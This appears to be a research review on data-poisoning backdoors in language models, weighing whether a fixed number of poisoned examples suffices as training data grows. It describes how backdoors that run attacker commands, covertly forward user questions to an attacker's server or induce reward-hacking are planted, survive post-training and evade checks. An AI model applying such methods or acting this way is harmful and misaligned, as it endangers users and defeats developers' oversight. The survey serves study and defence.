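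*SilentCall* covers 161 training runs on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, in which the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Its hidden-command backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples at every amount of clean data. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead, they found no steady trend. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with identical data but different random seeds had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

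The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models issued the hidden command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who wants the backdoor to activate only with the trigger therefore needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the command and enough clean ones for it to learn when not to issue it.

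The table compares the three fine-tuning experiments. Each group defined success differently.

| Study | Model | Behaviour | Size of dataset | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Switching language | 1,000 to 100,000 in total | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Agreeing to harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 in total | About 50 |
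| *SilentCall* | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Adding a hidden command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 |

The amount of clean data had little effect on the number of poisoned documents needed within each experiment, but that number differed by a factor of up to 20 between experiments. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a result for one behaviour in one setting. The more general finding is that the number needed changes little as clean data grows. *SilentCall* is a much weaker test of that finding because its clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

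None of these later runs repeats the pretraining experiment. In 2026, Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to plant a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's command, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. But like Zhang and colleagues, they kept the dataset the same size, so they couldn't measure how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with dataset size.

### What 250 documents have not been shown to do

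Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones require more poisoned documents. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether the pattern holds for larger models.

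They also measured the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had found that this backdoor survives such training, but they used at least 1 million poisoned tokens, more than twice the number in 250 of the later study's documents.

Souly and colleagues tested a simplified form of safety training on their language-switching backdoors. They treated German answers as the harmful behaviour and trained the poisoned models to reply in English even to questions in German. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. These results suggest that an attacker may need more poisoned documents to keep a backdoor in a finished chatbot than to plant it, though real safety training differs from this simplified form.

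*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar objection to applying the result to AI agents, which are models that act by running commands or using other software. It accepts that the experiments make poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible, but argues that they don't establish that 250 documents could teach a leading model to find and send out private data. The models in the experiments were much smaller than the leading ones, and the poison made them produce gibberish, which is a very different behaviour.

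## Why might a fixed number of examples be enough?

In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, but the results don't explain why. In results such as the Kearns and Li limit, the damage depends on the poisoned share because clean and poisoned examples disagree about the same inputs. A backdoor may avoid that disagreement. Researchers have also suggested that larger models learn more from each poisoned example, and that the number of training steps containing poison matters more than the amount of poison.

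### Clean data seldom contradict a trigger

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, that has an effect only when the trigger is in the input. Let $c$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's answer. On an example that has the attacker's answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-(1-p)\,c.$$

A poisoned example therefore raises $w$ by up to the learning rate. A clean example doesn't change $w$ because $c$ is 0, so adding clean data doesn't lower it.

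Clean data still have an indirect effect, because they train the rest of the model to give the attacker's answer a low probability. If they make the probability of gibberish one in a million, $w$ must rise to about 14 to bring it up to 50%, and if they make it one in a billion, $w$ must rise to about 21. The attacker therefore needs only about 50% more poison when gibberish starts out a thousand times less likely. The formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results showed a similarly weak dependence on clean data.

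Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a more general result. Their attacker takes $m$ random examples from one class, adds a trigger, gives them the label of the other class and inserts them into the training set. The learner then picks a rule that fits every training example, clean and poisoned. If the learner has a finite set $H$ of rules to choose from, the argument is short. A rule that resists the trigger on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of fitting all $m$ poisoned examples. The backdoor therefore works on a share $1-\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

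$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

About 170 poisoned examples are enough for a target of 90% success with 95% confidence when there are a million rules. The formula doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. For infinite sets of rules, Manoj and Blum replace $\ln|H|$ with the VC dimension, a standard measure of the set's complexity, and the result holds "regardless of the number of samples" of clean data.

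The argument requires a rule that fits the poison without changing any answers on clean inputs. Whether such a rule exists depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity, which is the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the learner could label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every clean image. A linear classifier can then give that pixel any weight without changing its answers on clean images, so an attacker can use the pixel as a trigger. If the clean data instead fill the whole input space, a linear classifier has no such freedom. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor of this kind is impossible when the memorization capacity is zero.

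Their theorem shows that a constant count is possible but doesn't predict a number like 250. The VC dimension of a network with billions of parameters is very large, so the bound would allow for far more poison than the experiments needed. The bound also grows with the model, while the amount of poison needed in the experiments did not. And language models don't fit every training example perfectly, especially when they see most documents only once.

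Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, links the number of poisoned examples needed to how hard the trigger is to learn. A poisoned model must tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, so it has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from such examples, an attacker can't plant it by poisoning. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko could plant a rule that depended on a single secret position, but did no better than chance with a rule built on a hard cryptographic problem. Differences in how hard the rules were to learn may partly explain why the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed anywhere from 50 to 1,000 examples.

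Memorisation of ordinary text also fits the lack-of-competition argument. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a model with 20 million parameters trained on about 65,000 passages, more than it could store. It memorised passages with many rare words best. Seventeen of the twenty passages it memorised most strongly contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the mostly English training data contained little else in those languages.

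### Three images among three million

Four years before the language-model experiments, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reported signs that a fixed number of poisoned examples could be enough. Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images by placing each image near its caption in a shared space. CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the nearest description.

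Their targeted attack paired one photograph with captions describing something else. After three such pairs were added to 3 million clean ones, the model gave the photograph the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. The attack used no trigger, but the clean data didn't include the photograph and so had no correct caption for it. The model trained for 30 epochs, so it processed poisoned pairs 90 times in all. The captions had to vary because the model could have matched a single caption to the photograph by moving the caption's embedding, which wouldn't have helped the attacker. Moving the photograph's embedding was easier when there were several captions.

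On a different dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time. The attack did worse than on the smaller dataset, despite the same poisoning rate and five times as many poisoned pairs. This doesn't fit the idea that a fixed number of examples is enough, although the datasets differed in more than size and the estimates came from only a few dozen models.

Carlini and Terzis made a cleaner comparison in a backdoor experiment by taking smaller samples of the same dataset. They measured how much the model's similarity score for two images rose when both carried the trigger. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million images but weakened at 2 and 3 million. Extra clean data may therefore have no visible effect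 on an attack that uses more poisoned images than it needs, even if the minimum number needed is rising.

### Clean data can overwrite what the poison taught

Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes and don't reserve a weight for the trigger. Training on clean text can therefore undo the effect of a poisoned example, even if that text doesn't contain the trigger.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this with harmless tasks in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to an arbitrary order. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In a model with 20 million parameters, training on ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the comparison task relied on. In a model with a billion parameters, the gradients from ordinary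 text were almost unrelated to the task, so the model retained more of what it had learned until the next example.

In some experiments, more clean data weakened memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger dataset. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

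These results and those of Souly and colleagues may both be right, because the experiments differ. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could recall particular texts, whereas Souly and colleagues used hundreds of different poisoned documents that all taught the same link between a trigger and gibberish. Wei and colleagues also used far more data relative to model size. For their smaller model, 500 billion tokens is about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, while Souly and colleagues never exceeded twice the optimal amount. No experiment has yet tested these differences separately.

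### Do larger models learn more from each example?

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models might offset the dilution by learning more from each poisoned document. Carlini and Terzis found a strong effect of this kind among small models. With the same poison, their backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, worked in only some training runs at 5 million, and worked every time at 30 million.

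To remove the influence of language, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. Larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, even though random bits contain no pattern that a larger model could exploit.

The models also got better at memorising with practice. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations, because those presentations typically came later in training. When the researchers replaced all the sequences partway through, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, then memorised some new sequences after seeing them once.

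If the same happens in language models, a longer training run would dilute the poison but also make the model learn it faster. The Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues showed no sign of faster learning, since copies of the model saved early and late in training needed about the same number of fully poisoned batches. But each batch held about 1,000 examples, so the test was too coarse to detect a moderate change.

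Huang and colleagues also derived a condition for when a simplified linear model keeps a rare feature:

$$\pi_r \lambda_r > \mu_N.$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the rare task's share of the data, $\lambda_r$ is how much the feature matters within that task, and $\mu_N$ is the value of the least useful common feature that a model of width $N$ has room for. If the model stays the same size, the minimum share is constant, so a fixed count eventually falls below it as the data grows. If the model grows, $\mu_N$ falls, and the minimum share falls with it. In their simulations, the value of a feature within each task fell with the square of its rank, so doubling the width cuts the minimum share to about a quarter, while doubling the data only halves a fixed count's share. In this simplified setting, growth in the model can therefore more than offset growth in the data.

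It is unclear whether that carries over to poison. The rarest task that Huang and colleagues tested appeared about once per 42 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents in the largest run by Souly and colleagues appeared about once per billion tokens. Model size also can't explain why extra clean data made so little difference when the model stayed the same. A lack of competition can explain that, and a larger model's faster learning may add to the effect.

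### Is there a minimum number of poisoned steps?

A hundred poisoned documents affect only one training step if they share a batch, but a hundred steps if each is in a different batch. This is why Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a minimum number of steps on poisoned data.

The evidence is that Pythia needed more poison in total when it was packed densely into batches. Raising the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50% only slightly reduced the number of training steps needed, so most of the extra poison in each batch was wasted.

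The main pretraining experiments can't test this idea because nearly every poisoned document landed in a different batch, so the number of poisoned documents was almost the same as the number of poisoned steps. The same is true of the language-switching tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which used batches of one example.

There is unlikely to be one fixed minimum number of steps, since Pythia needed only about four when every example in the batch was poisoned. The size of each step also matters. Raising the learning rate 16-fold in GPT-3.5-Turbo cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. It would have stayed at 90 if only the number of steps counted, and fallen to about six if only their combined length counted.

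Alternatively, the model may forget between poisoned steps. Huang and colleagues inserted the same total number of task examples either one per batch or in groups, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Models learned less well when the gaps were longer. Grouping the examples leaves fewer steps that contain any and more time between those steps, so this result fits the idea that steps matter and the idea that models forget equally well. Souly and colleagues found that gaps made little difference, but they only tested gaps of up to five steps.

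*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that, with a fixed amount of computation, models with a billion parameters reproduced less text word for word when they trained in smaller batches and so took more steps. The difference was largest for passages that appeared more than 32 times. Smaller batches can't reduce the number of steps in which a repeated passage appears, so something other than that number must affect memorisation.

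Tracking individual parameters through training might help to separate learning from forgetting. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this for memorised text in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, and found that the lower layers were the most involved in both. They did not study backdoors specifically.

### What a single quadratic neuron predicts

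Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation for the near-constant count, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ (the strength of the trigger) in a chosen direction $v$, and gives them the other class's label. Because $\pi$ is a share of one class, it is twice the poisoning rate for the whole training set.

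The model is a single neuron that computes

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

and chooses a class by the sign of the result. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second responds to the square of how far the input lies along a direction $u$. Seddik and Seddik compare a model without the squared term, which stands for a network whose internal features stay fixed, with one in which $u$ has adapted to the trigger, which stands for a network that learns new features.

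Without the squared term, the poison tilts the classifier in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. At test time the trigger moves the input a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, so its total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. With the squared term, the poison creates a trigger detector whose weight $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The detector squares the distance $\alpha$, which makes the effect proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the same success rate as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker needs

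$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ without feature learning,} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ with it.}$$

An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case.

Simulations based on three image datasets matched both predictions. In the simulation based on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. But the researchers drew the training points from bell curves fitted to the images and set $u$ to the ideal direction. When they let training find the direction, the learned direction reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment with the trigger.

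Seddik and Seddik call their result the "theoretical counterpart" of the finding by Souly and colleagues. But Seddik and Seddik's formulas use the poisoned share, $\pi$, and converting them to counts gives a different answer. If $m$ of the $n$ examples in the relevant class are poisoned, then $\pi = m/n$. With $m$ fixed, the required strength grows as $n^{1/4}$ with feature learning and $n^{1/2}$ without it.

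| Growth in training data | Trigger strength needed, with feature learning | Trigger strength needed, without | Poison count needed if the trigger stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 20 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Feature learning makes it much easier for an attacker who can strengthen the trigger to offset dilution. An attacker who can't must add poison in proportion to the data, with or without feature learning. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger in all their pretraining runs, so for this model to explain their results, something else would have to strengthen the trigger's effect as the data grew. A larger network might represent the trigger more distinctly, but the 600-million-parameter model would have had to represent it about 1.4 times as strongly when its data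 quadrupled, even though its size stayed the same.

Poisoning the neuron takes a fixed share of the data because training minimises the average error over all examples, so each poisoned example counts for less as clean ones are added. Manoj and Blum find that a fixed number is enough because their learner must fit every example, however rare. Language model training matches neither case exactly. It runs for a limited number of steps, and a poisoned document can change the model considerably in the step where it appears, even if its contribution to the average error is negligible.

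## Where does the near-constant count stop holding?

Souly and colleagues planted simple backdoors, usually scattered the poison at random through one stage of training, and mostly measured the result before any further training. Later studies changed these conditions and found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger, the training that follows and the kind of clean data around the poison. But these studies don't show that attackers need a fixed share of the data, because most of them never added clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed. The main exception is *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), in which adding clean data made the poison stronger.

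### A command that has to survive post-training

Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour than producing gibberish. Their backdoor makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and it has to survive post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a usable agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. Every model then went through the same clean post-training, with about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

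They tested two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger is a sequence of unusual characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary-string trigger is a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

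| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look stronger than a single try would. In the largest model, the ordinary-string trigger worked on 51% of single tries and the rare-string trigger on 2%. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is the fairer measure, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

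Average success rose with model size for both triggers, even though all three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents at the same poisoning rate. However, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned the preference data of 22 models and found that larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on the largest model with the rare-string trigger, using one training run for each amount. The attack's success rate was 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The first figure is the best of the three runs in the table, so the drop from a typical run would be smaller. The last two are too close and too noisy to rank. The agent never issued the command on these tasks without the trigger, so even 2,500 documents left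 a real but weak backdoor.

These runs can't show whether the attack depends on the poison rate or the poison count, because the clean data stayed the same. In a few other runs, Hu and colleagues varied the clean data by giving each model a dataset of roughly Chinchilla-optimal size. The table shows the three runs that used 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate by tokens | Success after post-training |
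|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle model had by far the strongest backdoor. We would expect that from the smallest dataset if the share of poison decided the outcome, or from the largest model if the count decided it and larger models learned more from each document. The middle model's backdoor was even stronger than in all three runs of the same model in the main experiment, which had ten times as many poisoned documents at four times the rate. Chance could explain much of this, because each row is a single run and results differ so much between random seeds.

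Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model and trigger, and the finished agent never issued the command. Those documents contain much less text than the 250 in the gibberish experiment, but nothing suggests that a few hundred are enough to produce this behaviour.

### Describing the behaviour or acting it out

Hu and colleagues compared two designs of poison document and found that the design mattered as much as the amount. Demonstration documents are sample conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declaration documents, such as manual pages or forum answers, describe the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as though it were an established fact, and include no sample conversations.

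All the results above come from declarations. Demonstrations at the same 0.1% rate were far less effective. In the largest model, they succeeded 3.2% of the time with the ordinary-string trigger, compared with 92.7% for declarations, and 0% of the time with the rare-string trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a declaration teaches something more like a belief, which those conversations don't correct. They didn't test this explanation directly.

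The backdoor's measured success also depends on when in training researchers test it. Right after pretraining, the ordinary-string trigger worked on an average of 30% of prompts in the largest model, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and success rose to 92%. The preference training and reinforcement learning that followed barely changed the success rate.

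### Clean training can suppress a backdoor

Clean post-training had the opposite effect on the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused a harmful request. The attacker added a trigger to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training with either DPO or RLHF then brought the success rate close to zero.

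Some of the backdoor survived and made poison in the next stage more effective. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after fine-tuning and DPO. The last column is an estimate that assumes the preference data had about 42,500 comparisons, as in Rando and Tramèr, whose choice of dataset Sanderson and colleagues followed.

| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference data poisoned | Attack success rate | Poisoned examples in total (estimate) |
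|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% | 180 |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% | 640 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 450 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% | 300 |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages together to get a total budget. By that measure, splitting a budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than putting it all in the preference data, and a less carefully split budget of 2.5% works worse than either. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while half a percent of the preference data is about 210. If the estimate is right, the 2.5% budget contains about a third fewer poisoned examples than the split 1.5% budget, which makes its weaker result less surprising. The advantage of splitting also looks larger in examples than in percentages, since about 450 examples split between the stages did better than about 640 in the preference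 data alone.

The order of the stages also mattered. In a pipeline of fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLHF, a clean DPO stage suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor so thoroughly that poisoned RLHF data could not revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, lasted into RLHF. An attacker who can reach only the fine-tuning data may therefore need much more poison than a test done right after fine-tuning would suggest, or may fail altogether.

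### Clean training can also strengthen one

Some backdoors grow stronger during later training, even when the attacker has no access to the data used in that training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data for Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, so that the models would occasionally forward the user's question to a server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models forwarded at most 0.2% of questions, which a routine check would probably miss.

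The developer then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The attacker had set up the server to return correct answers, so the few responses that used it earned more reward than the model's own attempts and became more common during training. In the main run on Qwen3-8B, the model forwarded no questions during the first 144 training steps and nearly all by step 300. Across the experiments, the share forwarded reached 40% to 98% for questions from the training data and 13% to 30% for unfamiliar ones.

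In this attack, the poison only has to make the behaviour frequent enough to appear during reinforcement learning and be rewarded. There is still a minimum dose. When Lai and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned with less poison, 600 steps of the same reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also affected how far a harmful behaviour spread. In a version where the server slipped insecure code into its replies, the share of insecure code in what Qwen3-8B later wrote on its own stayed at 2% without poison and reached 26% with 80 poisoned examples, 52% with 100 and 72% with 300.

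Besides poisoned data, this attack requires the server to stay reachable throughout reinforcement learning and the model to have internet access during training. Lai and colleagues consider it hard in practice to meet these conditions and also get access to the earlier training data. The amplification also depends on reward. Reinforcement learning would not amplify a backdoor that has no effect on the model's score, and would suppress one that lowers it.

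### Clean data can make poison work

In the studies so far, clean training came after the poison. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean examples with the poisoned ones, as Souly and colleagues had done, but chose clean examples that closely resembled the poison. These were the same kind of example, without the trigger that all the poisoned examples shared.

In one experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, which contained no German words. The student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared in a prompt, and never if it didn't. Longer training could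 not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, still without clean data, produced German at most 4% of the time.

The effect does not depend on a teacher model. In a second experiment, the poisoned examples paired requests for a bird species with names out of use since the 19th century. The researchers then checked whether the student answered unrelated questions as if it were still the 19th century. In a third, they trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7", and tested whether the patch also caused other digits to be classified as 7. The number of poisoned examples stayed fixed in each row of the table.

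| Behaviour with the trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without them | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading other digits as "7" | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In every row, the poisoning rate fell sharply while the attack became much more successful. If the poisoning rate determined the damage, the attack would have become less successful. A constant count doesn't fit these results either, since the same number of poisoned examples had almost no effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

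A fourth experiment studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits how a task is scored instead of doing it well. The poisoned examples were transcripts of such cheating, each with a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Developers sometimes add such prompts, hoping the model will learn to cheat only when asked. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt.

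The training set always had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the cheating prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the poison was diluted to 20%, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it stayed at about 4.5%. Because the total was fixed, dilution also cut the number of poisoned examples from 970 to about 194, so the attack did more damage with less poison by either measure. (These figures are the highest rates that each run reached during training, averaged over three runs.)

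### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Let $t$ be how strongly the student links the trait (German, for instance) to the task of continuing number lists, and let $g$ be how strongly it links the trait to the trigger. Each of the $n_p$ poisoned examples contains both the task and the trigger, so training pushes $t + g$ towards 1. Each of the $n_c$ clean examples contains the task without the trait, so it pushes $t$ towards 0. When the clean examples match the task exactly, training amounts to minimising

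$$n_p\,(t + g - 1)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. The task takes up most of the input and the trigger is only a name, so the student can link the trait to the task with a smaller change to itself. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. Without clean data, the student therefore attributes almost all of the trait to the task, and nothing shows when someone later asks it an ordinary question. Solving for the trigger's share gives

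$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_c}}.$$

As an illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $g$ is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. For clean data that resembles the poison less, they multiply $n_c$ by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens the effect.

When clean examples of the right kind are plentiful, the last term in the denominator approaches zero and $g$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. The limit is 0.25 with 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 with 5,000. In this model, the limit depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data, which is close to what Souly and colleagues observed.

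The experiments only partly agree with the formula. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists, so a minimum count does exist. But the formula leaves out batches, and when the poison was so sparse that an average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poison in web-scale pretraining data is nearly always that sparse, and Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so clean data may not strengthen poison in pretraining.

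The kind of clean data also matters. In the reward-hacking experiment, the researchers replaced the matching clean examples with public datasets while keeping the poison at 20%. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions and to 6.0% with maths problems, about the same as with poison alone. In the German experiment, general instructions produced no backdoor at all. Two training sets with the same poison count and poisoning rate can therefore give opposite results. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could also find nothing wrong.

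### Poison that has to compete with clean data

Clean data seldom contradict a backdoor, but poison without a trigger must change how the model responds to inputs that the clean data also cover. Lai and colleagues compared the two cases on Qwen3-8B. Teaching the model to forward questions only when a trigger was present took 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while teaching it to forward every question took about 3,000 to reach a similar level. They suggest that poison without a trigger has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer directly. This fits the idea that competition raises the poison requirement, but they didn't vary the amount of clean data, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the requirement grows with it.

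Medical falsehoods are a more realistic case because they compete with a great deal of accurate medical text on the web. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when Alber and colleagues made misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% and the model's scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. The attack had an effect despite the competing text, but a much smaller one than a successful backdoor has.

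This result doesn't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the poison count, because it comes from one rate on one dataset. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the 2,000 false articles fixed and add true ones on the same subject.

The damage done by a fixed number of poisoned articles likely depends on their subject. In the supplement to their paper, Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms appear in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. If true text on a subject dilutes false text, 2,000 false articles should do more damage when they are about a rarely mentioned medicine than when they are about high blood pressure.

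Fu and colleagues tried to poison preference training so that models became less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions whenever a trigger appeared. Each attack used 3,098 poisoned comparisons, or 5% of the dataset. Truthfulness and honesty were much harder to damage. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the attacks lowered the helpfulness score by 48 points, truthfulness by 15 and honesty by 7. Pretraining may make models more resistant to giving false answers than unhelpful ones. But the researchers selected different comparisons for each attack and scored each quality separately, so the gap may partly reflect the measurements.

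They also varied the amount of poison, from 0.01% to 5% of a set of 160,800 comparisons. Here the attacker wanted the model to mention a brand when the trigger appeared. For Llama 3 and the carmaker Tesla, the share $f$ of answers that mentioned the brand closely followed

$$\log f = 143\,r - 7.41,$$

where $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplied the mentions by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but this formula doesn't support that. At a rate of 0.1%, it predicts a rise from 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

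The dataset never changed size, so the same results can be written in terms of the poison count $P$:

$$\log f = 143 \times \frac{P}{160{,}800} - 7.41.$$

The two formulas fit the measurements equally well. But for a dataset ten times as large, the first predicts that the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned comparisons for the same effect, and the second predicts no increase.

Other choices changed the outcome even when the rate and the count stayed the same. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, a trigger that read naturally at the end of a question raised Llama 3's mentions of Tesla by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 96.6 points for a trigger that looked out of place. The natural trigger raised mentions by 94.8 points when Fu and colleagues poisoned the earlier fine-tuning data instead of the preference data.

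## What changes for large models when the budget is a count?

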